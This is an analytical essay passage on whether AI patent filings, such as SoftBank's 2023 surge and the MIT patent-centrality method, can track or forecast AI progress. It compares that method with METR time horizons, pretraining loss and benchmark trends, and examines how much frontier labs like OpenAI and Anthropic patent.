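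The effect is similar in the wider count of AI inventions. *AI 相关的发明专利制度问题解析* (佐佐木, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter on Japanese patent law, gives the patent office's figures for AI-related filings, which rose by 2,111, from 9,334 in 2022 to 11,445 in 2023. SoftBank's business applications from 2020 to 2023 include 2,434 that the office classes as AI-related. If most of those date from 2023, as seems likely, all other applicants together filed about as many AI applications in 2023 as in 2022.

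A staff competition is the most likely cause of the campaign. SoftBank Group (2023) told shareholders that in May and June 2023 it had invited employees across the group to suggest uses for generative AI, and had received about 52,000 ideas in ten days. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, also wrote that he had come up with about 630 inventions in eight months, most of them about highly capable AI, and that he expected most such ideas to be duds. By December the competition had become monthly and had gathered more than 110,000 ideas, according to *ソフトバンクのAI取組み*, a presentation to Japan's economy ministry by two SoftBank executives, 牧園 and 丹波 (2023).

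None of these documents says that the ideas became patents. However, SoftBank's rules for a later student contest allow the group's intellectual property staff to file applications on the entries, so the company has used that route or at least prepared for it. The dates also fit. Virtually all of SoftBank's families were published in 2025, so under the 18-month rule their earliest filing dates are July 2023 or later. That would put their filing in the six months after the first competition.

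WIPO interprets the filings differently, as the arrival of a new type of patent owner that is building AI infrastructure, models and applications together. SoftBank has invested in all three, but that doesn't explain why thousands of applications came in one burst. The company also doesn't appear to expect much value abroad from most of its business-software patents. It had 9,686 business-software families for 2020 to 2023, the third most in the world, but it isn't among the top ten for international families. The tenth company has 587, so at most about 6 per cent of SoftBank's families can be international.

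A staff competition to file patents can look like a national breakthrough in the data. Someone tracking the spread of AI might have concluded in 2025 that Japanese industry was catching up. Forecasters can guard against this mistake by recalculating every growth rate without its largest contributor. They can also count the organisations that file, since a single campaign adds only one to that number however many applications it produces.

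### Counting by filing date

Economists who use patents can reply that WIPO's series uses publication dates, which adds a delay of a year and a half. Dating inventions by filing date instead moves the surge back to 2023 and nearly eliminates the delay, because companies tend to file soon after they invent.

Filing dates are better for writing history. SoftBank filed its applications in 2023, right after the competition that probably produced them, so sorting by filing date lets an analyst trace the cause. But outsiders could read almost none of the applications before 2025, whichever date the analyst uses.

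A count of patents by filing year can still be incomplete 20 months after the year ends. The Japan Patent Office ran the search for its survey in August 2025 and stopped at filings from 2023 because later years were too incomplete. It warns that even the 2023 count probably understates the effect of generative AI on foreign companies. Foreign applicants who use the international filing system have up to 30 months from the first filing to bring an application to Japan, so an invention first filed in December 2023 could arrive as late as June 2026.

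Patent offices receive every application on the day it is filed, so they could in principle release monthly totals by subject without waiting for publication or revealing what any application contains. This would remove most of the 18-month delay and would be the most useful single improvement to patents as a warning system. For its business-software survey, however, the Japanese office's analysts searched a commercial database called Patentfield, and the warnings about unpublished applications show that they worked with the same delayed record as everyone else.

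Publishing patent totals faster would still have revealed the surge only after ChatGPT's release. Japan's business-software filings rose by only 8 per cent in 2022 and then by 78 per cent in 2023, after the release. The main cause of the 2023 rise was probably a competition that began six months after ChatGPT came out. A patent office that published monthly totals could have announced a surge in late 2023, when generative AI was already in the news every day, but it might have mistaken one company's filings for a national trend. The totals would also have included almost nothing from laboratories such as OpenAI, which file very few patents.

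An office would also need the right categories. The Japan Patent Office now tracks Transformer patents separately, but it could not have done so in May 2017, when Google filed and the design had no public name. Staff would have placed the application among neural networks in general. Early totals by subject can show that an established category is growing, but they won't show a new idea separately until someone creates a category for it.

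Patent filings on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, may have come before the advances they describe. IFI CLAIMS reports that agentic AI made up 9 per cent of worldwide AI applications in 2025, up from 5 per cent in its previous study. IFI says these applications were filed in 2025, but patent offices had not yet published most of that year's filings when the study appeared in July 2026. The count must therefore rest largely on applications published in 2025, which inventors would mostly have filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

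Patent applications for AI agents were probably filed before agents became, according to WIPO, perhaps the most widely discussed trend in generative AI, but outsiders could read them only once that discussion was under way. The size of the increase in applications is also uncertain. IFI's press release gives worldwide growth in agentic AI patent applications as 59 per cent over one year and 137 per cent over two, but its full report gives 59 per cent as the two-year figure.

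## What rate of AI progress does the method give, and does it match what is measured?

Patent counts measure how much inventors file, which is a poor guide to how fast AI improves. The MIT team built its method to estimate the speed of improvement, and Christopher Magee has applied it to AI with Reza Rezazadegan and Mahdi Sharifzadeh. Their paper, *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, estimates K for more than thirty branches of AI.

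### Sorting AI into branches

The team first tried a search recipe that WIPO had published in 2019, but many of the high-centrality patents it returned had little to do with the branch in question. They switched to a stricter recipe from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It treats a patent as AI if the patent meets one of three conditions:

- it has one of a set of AI codes in the international classification
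- it has one of a set of codes in a second classification scheme, and also contains an AI keyword
- it contains three AI keywords, whatever its codes

They searched for keywords only in abstracts and claims, because many patents mention a branch of AI in their background section without using it. This left 19,978 US patents granted by September 2020. About 87 per cent of them also appear in the US patent office's AI dataset, but this is weak evidence that they are relevant, because Fang and colleagues found many unrelated patents in that dataset.

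The keywords also determined which branch a patent belonged to, and a patent could belong to several. The list of branches follows WIPO's. Technical branches are ways of building AI, such as deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Functional branches are things AI does, such as recognising speech.

The team then recalculated centrality on a network of more than six million patents and 85 million citations. To include recent patents, they used the average centrality of the patents that each AI patent cites. However, their coefficients match those that *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* gives for a different input, the centrality of a domain's own patents three years after grant. Using that paper's equation for cited patents would lower every rate by 7 to 9 per cent, which is small compared with the method's other errors.

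### The estimated rates

| Branch | Kind | Estimated K | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | functional | 1.96 | 4 months |
| Predictive analytics | functional | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Dialogue | functional | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Rule-based machine learning | technical | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Multi-task learning | technical | 0.86 | 10 months |
| Knowledge representation | functional | 0.76 | 11 months |
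| Logic programming | technical | 0.73 | 11 months |
| Meta-learning | technical | 0.69 | 12 months |
| Semi-supervised learning | technical | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Robotics | functional | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Computer vision | functional | 0.47 | 18 months |
| Brain-computer interfaces | functional | 0.10 | 7 years |

Rule-based machine learning finds many local rules in a dataset instead of fitting one model to all of it. Multi-task learning trains a system on several problems at once, and meta-learning designs or tunes the learning process. Knowledge representation encodes facts about the world in a form computers can use.

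The paper puts deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, among the technical branches with average or low rates, so both should have a K below about 0.65. Rezazadegan and colleagues call the deep learning result perhaps their most striking. Deep learning has far more patents than rule-based machine learning, but a smaller share of them are highly central.

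They conclude that rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning and knowledge representation matter most for AI's future, and that deep learning should borrow from them. They also think a shortage of computing power could slow deep learning, citing an estimate that improving a model's performance k-fold takes about k⁹ times the computing in practice. By that estimate, doubling performance would take about 512 times as much computing.

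For AI as a whole, the paper reports a K second only to that of optical communication among the 30 technologies with measured rates. Optical communication has a measured K of 0.651, so AI's estimated K must be lower, which implies a doubling time of at least about 13 months. However, this ranking compares an estimated rate for AI with measured rates for the other technologies. The same equation gives electronic computation an estimated K of 1.02, so AI would rank below computing hardware if all the rates were estimated.

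The technical branches also differ too little to be ranked. The MIT method ranked the 30 measured technologies fairly well, but their rates differ by up to fiftyfold. The estimates for semi-supervised learning and rule-based machine learning differ by a factor of only 1.4. The method's 95 per cent interval runs from about a quarter of an estimate to three times it, so the K for rule-based machine learning could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 2.8.

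The team knew of no agreed measure of AI performance, so they could not check the rates against one. Instead, they looked for reasons why each rate made sense. They suggest that robotics improves slowly because it has physical parts, and that language processing improves quickly because there is so much text to learn from. These reasons are plausible, but someone could probably have found equally plausible ones for a different ranking.

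### What has driven frontier models

Frontier models have improved mainly through deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, the two approaches that the paper ranked low. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most current AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. That predictor is a deep neural network, which developers then train further with reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

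OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and o3 scores 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports these scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI compiles the index from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

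The paper's advice on multi-task learning could be defended on the grounds that a single language model now translates, writes code and does mathematics, which is multi-task learning in a loose sense. But such a model is also a neural network, and the paper found that multi-task learning was among the branches whose patents overlapped most with deep learning's. When two groups overlap, a gap of 0.2 or more between their rates is little evidence of which idea is responsible. Rule-based machine learning, which had the highest technical rate, has no comparable defence.

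The method did better with language. It gave text generation the highest rate of any branch, using patents granted more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The journal received the manuscript two months before that release, but the paper appeared in April 2024, when ChatGPT was already famous. This is the best evidence that the method can be useful for AI, but it is only one success. Text generation may have scored high partly because it is software, since the 20 highest rates in the MIT survey all went to software domains. A K of 1.96 is also in the range where no measured technology supports the equation.

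### Computing power and researchers

Rezazadegan and colleagues treat K as a built-in property of a technology, which extra spending does not raise. If they are right, money spent on deep learning cannot make it a fast-improving field. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, start from the opposite assumption, that AI progress depends on how much computing power and how many researchers go into it. Their model is a standard one from economics:

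output = A × C^0.2 × L^0.8

Here C is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a constant for productivity. The exponents come from US national accounts rather than from a fit to the AI data. In 2017, about 80 per cent of the value that research organisations added went to pay staff, and in economic theory this share equals the exponent on labour in a competitive market.

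In such a model, computing power adds a fifth of its own growth rate to the growth rate of output. Computing power that doubles every two years grows at a rate of 0.347 a year, so it adds 0.069 to the growth rate of output, which is enough to double output every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk find that papers and patents on AI have both doubled about every ten years over the past half century, while computing resources doubled about every two. The model matches these figures exactly only if the number of researchers stays the same, because any growth in their number would make output double sooner.

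Papers and patents are rough measures of progress, so Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index, like those for stock markets, from 8,858 benchmarks. Each benchmark pairs a task with a dataset, such as translating a particular set of English sentences into German. For each day, they calculate the percentage improvement over the previous best on every benchmark where someone set a record. They average these improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries, then multiply the average by the number of records divided by the number of benchmarks added in the past year.

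Suppose two benchmarks have new records on the same day. One has 30 entries and improved by 2 per cent, and the other has 10 entries and improved by 6 per cent. The average, weighted by number of entries, is 3 per cent. If researchers had added 200 benchmarks in the past year, the index would rise that day by 3 per cent × 2 ÷ 200, or 0.03 per cent.

This index and the team's other benchmark series double about every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than patents over the full period. But patents have grown just as fast as the benchmarks since 2012, so the ten-year doubling is an average over five decades, not the current pace. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect their model assumed too little computing power for these years, because AI's share of all computing was rising. Sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, equalled 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent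 in 2022.

By one estimate, the computing power used to train leading models doubled every 18 months until 2010 and every six months from then to 2022. Doubling every six months is a continuous growth rate of 1.39 per year. A fifth of this is 0.28, which gives a doubling of output every 2.5 years, close to what the benchmarks show. The simple model therefore works fairly well, but someone has to enter the change in computing growth by hand. Patents sped up along with the benchmarks, and the series show no sign that they sped up earlier.

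### What evaluators have measured

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

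The time horizon has been doubling faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110 days. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a time horizon that doubled every 210 days would have reached only about seven and a half hours by November 2026.

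A forecast that assumes a constant rate of progress can fail quickly. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours to allow for some acceleration. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low.

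The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

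The time horizon also mainly covers tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful.

A second record covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers score it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code.

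METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The cause of this break is open to dispute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the break was partly catching up, and the new rate might not last. Capability indices such as the ECI show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

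### Why these rates do not convert into K

Each of these trends can be turned into a K. Something that doubles every 3.6 months has a K of 0.693 ÷ 0.3 years, or 2.3. The loss is already a logarithm, so its yearly fall is a K, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Another row in the table below comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which compares three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance.

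| What people measured | Reported trend | K |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2022 to early 2026 | falls 0.022 a year | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 | falls 0.156 a year | 0.16 |
| Douglas and Verstyuk's benchmark measures | double every 2.5 to 3 years | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Computing needed for fixed performance | halves every 6 to 8 months | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Time horizon, long-run trend | doubles every 210 days | 1.2 |
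| Time horizon, November 2026 report | doubles every 3.6 months | 2.3 |

The largest value is about a hundred times the smallest. The first row implies that AI improved more slowly between 2022 and early 2026 than permanent magnets did over recent decades, while the last implies that AI now improves faster than any technology in the MIT team's sample. Almost any patent estimate would match one of these rows. The estimated K of 1.2 for dialogue equals the long-run trend in time horizons, and the 1.96 for text generation is close to the 1.9 implied by the 2025 doubling time. Neither match is good evidence for the method, because nobody had said beforehand which measure the patents should predict.

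The MIT team's general answer to this problem, given in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, is that K is approximately the same for different measures of productivity within one domain. This clearly does not hold for the AI measures in the table, though it may hold for solar panels or batteries, where the reasonable measures are closely related.

K depends on the unit used to measure progress. If an analyst reported the square root of the time horizon, the trend would still be exponential, but K would fall by half, from 2.3 to 1.15. The best-known measures of technology avoid this problem because something outside the measure fixes the unit. For example, two identical solar panels give twice the power of one and cost about twice as much. It is much less clear that a model with a ten-hour horizon is twice as good as one with a five-hour horizon.

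Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has steps of equal size, so the claim that AI is improving exponentially has no clear meaning.

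Pretraining loss also has a floor above zero, because real text is never perfectly predictable. Falling at 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years, so the trend cannot continue for long. Small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in what models do. Between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematical results, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

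Loss also leaves out progress made after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall.

The closest equivalent of K for AI is probably the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, because halving it halves a cost. This measure has a K of 1.0 to 1.4, well above the patent estimate for deep learning, which is below about 0.65. Cheaper computing should widen the gap. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the cost of a given performance falls faster, adding about 0.35 to K. The patent estimate therefore looks too low by at least half, although the method's error range is just about wide enough to cover the difference.

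### Estimating K over moving windows

A single K cannot show a break in trend, because it averages over the whole period. An analyst could try to detect one by calculating mean centrality, X, from only the last two years of patents, repeating this every quarter and watching for a rise.

Sampling error would not prevent the method from detecting a doubling of K in a large branch of AI. Patent ranks run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 if they are evenly spread, so the average rank of 100 patents has a standard error of about 0.03. Under the MIT equation, K doubles when X rises by 0.11. With 100 patents in each of two windows, a rise of that size would be 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is reasonably good evidence of a real change. With 25 in each, it would be only 1.4 times, which could easily be chance, and small branches of AI may have no more than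 25 patents in a short window.

The equation also limits how large a break it can produce. Because X cannot exceed 1, K cannot go much above 3.5, so a branch with a K of 0.65 could speed up by a factor of about five at most. No set of patents could make the equation produce a sevenfold break like the one in OpenAI's loss record.

Timing is a worse problem, because the MIT method uses only granted US patents. A patent application filed in February 2026 for an idea behind that month's break would probably enter the network as a granted patent between 2028 and 2030. METR identified the break by November 2026, although OpenAI kept its loss figures private for months.

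Moving windows work much better on direct measurements. This kind of analysis produced the successive doubling times of 210, 185 and 135 days, and it showed a change of pace within months rather than years.

A window also blurs a break caused by a new kind of model, because it mixes that kind with the others and shows a gradual rise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures had sped up, and that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit those three best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

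The breaks also came at different times in different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, separates the ECI scores by laboratory. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A patent domain pools every company that files, so its average would merge the two changes even if both companies patented their work.

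### Chips as a check

For computing hardware, the patent method gives a K of 1.02, about three times the measured rate. Douglas and Verstyuk report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, which is a K of about 0.35. The MIT team's separate measurements for electronic computation give 0.33. Over five years, a K of 0.33 gives a fivefold improvement, while the patent estimate gives a 164-fold one.

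The method is still better suited to hardware than to AI. Buyers and makers of chips agree on what to measure, and the unit has a fixed meaning, since two chips can do twice as many calculations as one. Performance records go back decades, and hardware companies have patented heavily throughout. The rate of improvement has been fairly steady, as the method requires, although Douglas and Verstyuk note that many researchers think it has slowed recently.

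The patent method correctly placed computing among the faster technologies, but the estimate was much too high, as anyone using it to forecast prices would have discovered within a year or two. Rule-based machine learning has no comparable record of performance, so an equally large error in its K of 0.92 could go unnoticed indefinitely.

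## How much of frontier AI work is patented at all?

Every estimate so far covers only inventions that someone chose to patent. The companies that train the most capable AI models have filed very different numbers of patents, and some have filed almost none. Whether a forecaster can infer trends from their filings depends on what share of their inventions they patent, and even more on whether that share stays the same from year to year.

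### What other industries leave unpatented

Nobody keeps a register of unpatented inventions, so researchers either ask companies how much they patent or take a list of inventions compiled for another purpose and look for matching patents.

Anthony Arundel and Isabelle Kabla (1998) used a survey of 604 of Europe's largest industrial firms. On average, weighted by sales, the firms applied for patents on about 36 per cent of their product innovations and 25 per cent of their process innovations (new ways of making things). The share for products ranged from 8 per cent in textiles to 79 per cent in pharmaceuticals.

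Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh (2000) explained much of this reluctance with a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. They asked managers what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected.

| Method | Product innovations | Process innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

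In most industries, managers relied on patents less than on any other method of protecting their inventions. The gap was widest for processes, which makes sense because a rival can buy a product and take it apart but can't easily inspect the factory. A method for training an AI model is a process in this sense, while a chat window is part of the product.

Fontana and colleagues (2013) took the second route. They searched for US patents on the 1977 to 2004 winners of the R&D 100 Awards, a magazine's yearly choice of 100 significant new products, and found patents for only about one winner in ten. The true share is probably higher, since an outsider can miss a patent whose wording doesn't resemble the product. But even if it were three in ten, most of these products would be missing from a patent network.

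Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of AI laboratories, so the evidence on them is indirect.

### What the laboratories hold

WIPO counts 35 patent filings by OpenAI worldwide as of late 2025, compared with 1,083 generative AI patent families for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 865 for Microsoft. Filings and families are slightly different units, but that doesn't explain a ratio of about 30 to 1, and hardly anyone would argue that Google has invented 30 times as much as OpenAI. SoftBank, after its 2023 filing campaign, has 85 times as many families as OpenAI has filings. Differences in patent counts between companies mostly reflect how willing they are to file.

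It is therefore wrong to say that frontier laboratories in general don't patent. Google does, and increasingly. For three of the companies, WIPO also says how many families offices published in 2024 or 2025, which gives a rough idea of the change in pace:

| Company | Families, 2014–2025 | Average per year, 2014–2023 | Average per year, 2024–2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1,083 | 44 | 320 | 7 |
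| IBM | 821 | 60 | 110 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia | 497 | 16 | 167 | 10 |

Worldwide, the same average rose a little more than fivefold. Nvidia may have become much more inventive in generative AI, because it has moved from chips into software and models. It may also have told its lawyers to file more, and patent counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Firms that sell patent analysis publish more detailed portfolios, which are useful as leads. Lumenci's *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 58 OpenAI patents in September 2025, well above WIPO's 35 at about the same time. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counts 69 families by July 2026. OpenAI filed 49 of these itself and acquired the other 20 when it bought the chip designer Rain and the database maker Rockset. Its own earliest filing dates from mid-2022, after it had built GPT-3 and published its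 method of training models on human feedback.

Anthropic is a more extreme case. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) lists 61 patent documents in 18 families, and Anthropic acquired 60 of the 61. According to PatentVest, the one patent Anthropic developed itself covers an agent that operates a computer, and IBM's name is on the oldest of the acquired ones. Lumenci nonetheless reads the portfolio's mix of networking and software as reflecting Anthropic's own emphasis on AI infrastructure. The mix reflects the sellers' interests at least as much. An analyst who sorts patents by current owner and original filing date would credit Anthropic with inventions that predate the company. Sorting by original applicant avoids this error.

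PatentVest and WIPO agree that OpenAI mainly patents features of its products, such as code generation, image generation and text editing. PatentVest also states that none of the patents covers a model's architecture, its pretraining or the methods that make it behave well, but its own table lists six documents under training, scaling and safety, and it describes at length another patent that covers a training method, so WIPO's more cautious description is probably right.

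### Patent, secret or paper

A laboratory with a new method can patent it, publish it or say nothing, and it can combine these to some extent.

| | Patent | Trade secret | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders learn | How to carry out the claimed method | Nothing, unless it leaks or they work it out | Whatever the researchers include |
| When they learn it | Usually 18 months after filing | Perhaps never | The day it appears |
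| What the owner can stop | Anyone using the method, including people who invented it independently | Theft and breach of confidence | Nothing, though later patents on the same method become invalid |
| How long it lasts | About 20 years from filing | As long as the secret holds | Permanently |

Google filed for a patent on the Transformer 20 days before publishing the paper, so it got both a patent and the credit. US law gives inventors a year after publishing to file, but in most other countries publishing first immediately forfeits the right to a patent.

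Secrecy is attractive in a field that moves this quickly. Wright, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that it offers immediate protection, costs little and requires no application, whereas a patent can take so long to be granted that the technology is already obsolete. Secrecy also covers things that can't be patented, such as training data or the knowledge of which approaches failed. That knowledge may be among the most valuable things a laboratory has if it spends heavily on experiments.

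Secrecy does not stop a rival from finding and using the same method independently, and protection ends once the information becomes public, even by accident. Employees who change jobs may also take secrets with them. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI accuses a former employee of giving Apple confidential files on an unreleased product, and that Apple has made nearly identical allegations in the same court. Wright adds that suing over a stolen secret can expose it.

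A company that keeps a method secret also risks someone else patenting it. US law gives earlier commercial users only a limited defence. Publishing removes the risk, which is one reason a company might give away an idea it doesn't intend to patent.

### Why training methods are hard to police

A patent is worth little if its owner can't tell who is using the invention. A company can look for copying in a rival's chat interface because the interface is public. PatentVest reports that OpenAI's patent on prompt caching, which reuses work on repeated text, also claims the 50 per cent discount for reused input. If a competitor offered the same discount, it would appear on the competitor's price list.

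Training happens once, inside a company's own data centres. The finished model's answers reveal very little about the order of its training data, how the developers adjusted its learning rate or how they rewarded it during reinforcement learning. Even when a company releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, outsiders can work out the architecture but not the training recipe. A patent owner who suspected copying would need some evidence before suing, and the defendant would hold most of it.

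US law also limits method patents by geography, since someone infringes one by carrying out the method in the United States. The law covers imported products made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that this applies to physical articles and not information. A company that trained a model overseas using a patented method and served it to American customers would have a good argument that it had not infringed the patent.

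The patent would also have disclosed the method to every competitor. Patenting a training method therefore has a low expected return, and the disclosure does a lot of competitive harm. This probably explains the contents of OpenAI's portfolio better than a general dislike of patents does. It also means that the patented share of AI work is biased in the worst direction for a forecaster, because companies have the most reason to hide the methods that make models more capable.

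One exception is an OpenAI patent that, as PatentVest describes it, covers a way of teaching a model to use a keyboard and mouse. Developers first train a small "labeler" model on videos paired with the actions that people took. They then use it to guess the actions in a huge collection of unlabelled internet video, and train a second model on the result. OpenAI filed the application in April 2023, about two years before computer-use agents became a competitive product category. But the method closely resembles one that OpenAI researchers had published in June 2022, in a paper on learning to play Minecraft from online videos, so OpenAI gave up no secrets by filing.

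### Patents timed to product launches

The product patents give almost no advance notice of the products. According to PatentVest, OpenAI filed the patent for Canvas, its writing tool, three days before launching it. Four patents on video generation have a priority date of 14 February 2024, the day before OpenAI announced its video model Sora. A company that wants patents outside the United States has to file before it shows the invention to the public, and it has little reason to file much sooner. Applications are normally published 18 months after their priority date, so outsiders could have read the Sora applications in August 2025.

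OpenAI has sometimes shortened this delay. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that nine of the company's applications had already been granted, some within nine or ten months of filing, while applicants now wait an average of 22 months for a first response. A granted patent is public even if its application wasn't. OpenAI paid fees and accepted a shorter patent term to get this speed. IPKat concluded that the company prioritized quick grants, perhaps because it wanted patents it could enforce or use in negotiations.

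Accelerated examination complicates comparisons over time. If a company switches to it from ordinary examination, some of its patents appear nine months earlier than they otherwise would have, and a chart by publication date shows a jump unrelated to new inventions.

### What US law allows a company to patent

American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics. This can make machine learning hard to patent, since a neural network is largely arithmetic done on a computer. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about a computerised way of settling financial trades, the Supreme Court confirmed a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the claim survives only if it adds an inventive concept, and running the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't count.

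Economists at the US patent office reported in 2020 that, during the 18 months after *Alice*, applicants in the affected technologies became 31 per cent more likely to receive an eligibility rejection in the office's first response. The office issued more generous guidance in January 2019, and the likelihood fell by 25 per cent over the following year.

The main case on machine learning is *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations should show which broadcast. The Federal Circuit ruled the patents invalid because they applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. According to Wright, a claim has to show a concrete improvement in how the AI itself works.

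Later in 2025, however, the patent office became more open to patenting improvements of that kind. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned an eligibility rejection of a Google DeepMind application, which covers training one model on a series of tasks without losing its skill at the earlier ones. The panel regarded this as an improvement to how the model itself operates. The office then made the decision a precedent and added it to its instructions for examiners.

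Courts are therefore most receptive to patents on better training methods and architectures, where infringement is hardest to prove. Claims on product features are easier to enforce because copying is visible, but courts are more likely to invalidate them as generic AI applied to some task. Companies have responded to both eligibility law and the difficulty of detection, and the balance between these pressures has changed at least three times since 2014.

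Lawsuits over AI patents are still few. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026), a column by a patent lawyer, counts 53 lawsuits in 2025 asserting patents in the class that includes machine learning, compared with more than 32,000 US patents granted in that class the same year. Most of the concluded court cases ended in settlement, voluntary dismissal or a ruling that the patent was invalid. Patent owners did better before the patent office's appeal board, where they at least partly won most of the time. The lawyer infers that the main weakness of these patents is eligibility, meaning whether the invention is the kind of thing that can be patented. That is plausible, because most challenges at the board can argue only that an invention was old or obvious, not that it was ineligible.

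### Filing to deter lawsuits

Some companies patent mainly to avoid being sued. If two competitors each own enough patents to damage the other, neither gains much by suing. Cohen and his colleagues found this motive common in industries whose products combine many patentable parts, such as semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, where firms used patents to force rivals to negotiate. AI services are more like these products than like drugs, where one patent may protect a whole product.

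In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, provided that the other party doesn't threaten or bring a claim against it, help anyone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The last condition is very broad, since a successful competitor arguably harms OpenAI. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, suspects that the promise may amount to little more than public relations. The journal article *OpenAI's patent pledge* argues that the pledge is hard for others to rely on because its conditions are vague and it has no stated duration. The pledge also doesn't commit OpenAI to filing any particular number of patents.

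Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought that OpenAI might be preparing for suits from competitors and from patent-assertion entities, companies that make money by enforcing patents. A defensive portfolio is little use against patent-assertion entities, because they have no products that could infringe its patents. Published papers are a better defence, as they may show that the plaintiff's invention wasn't new.

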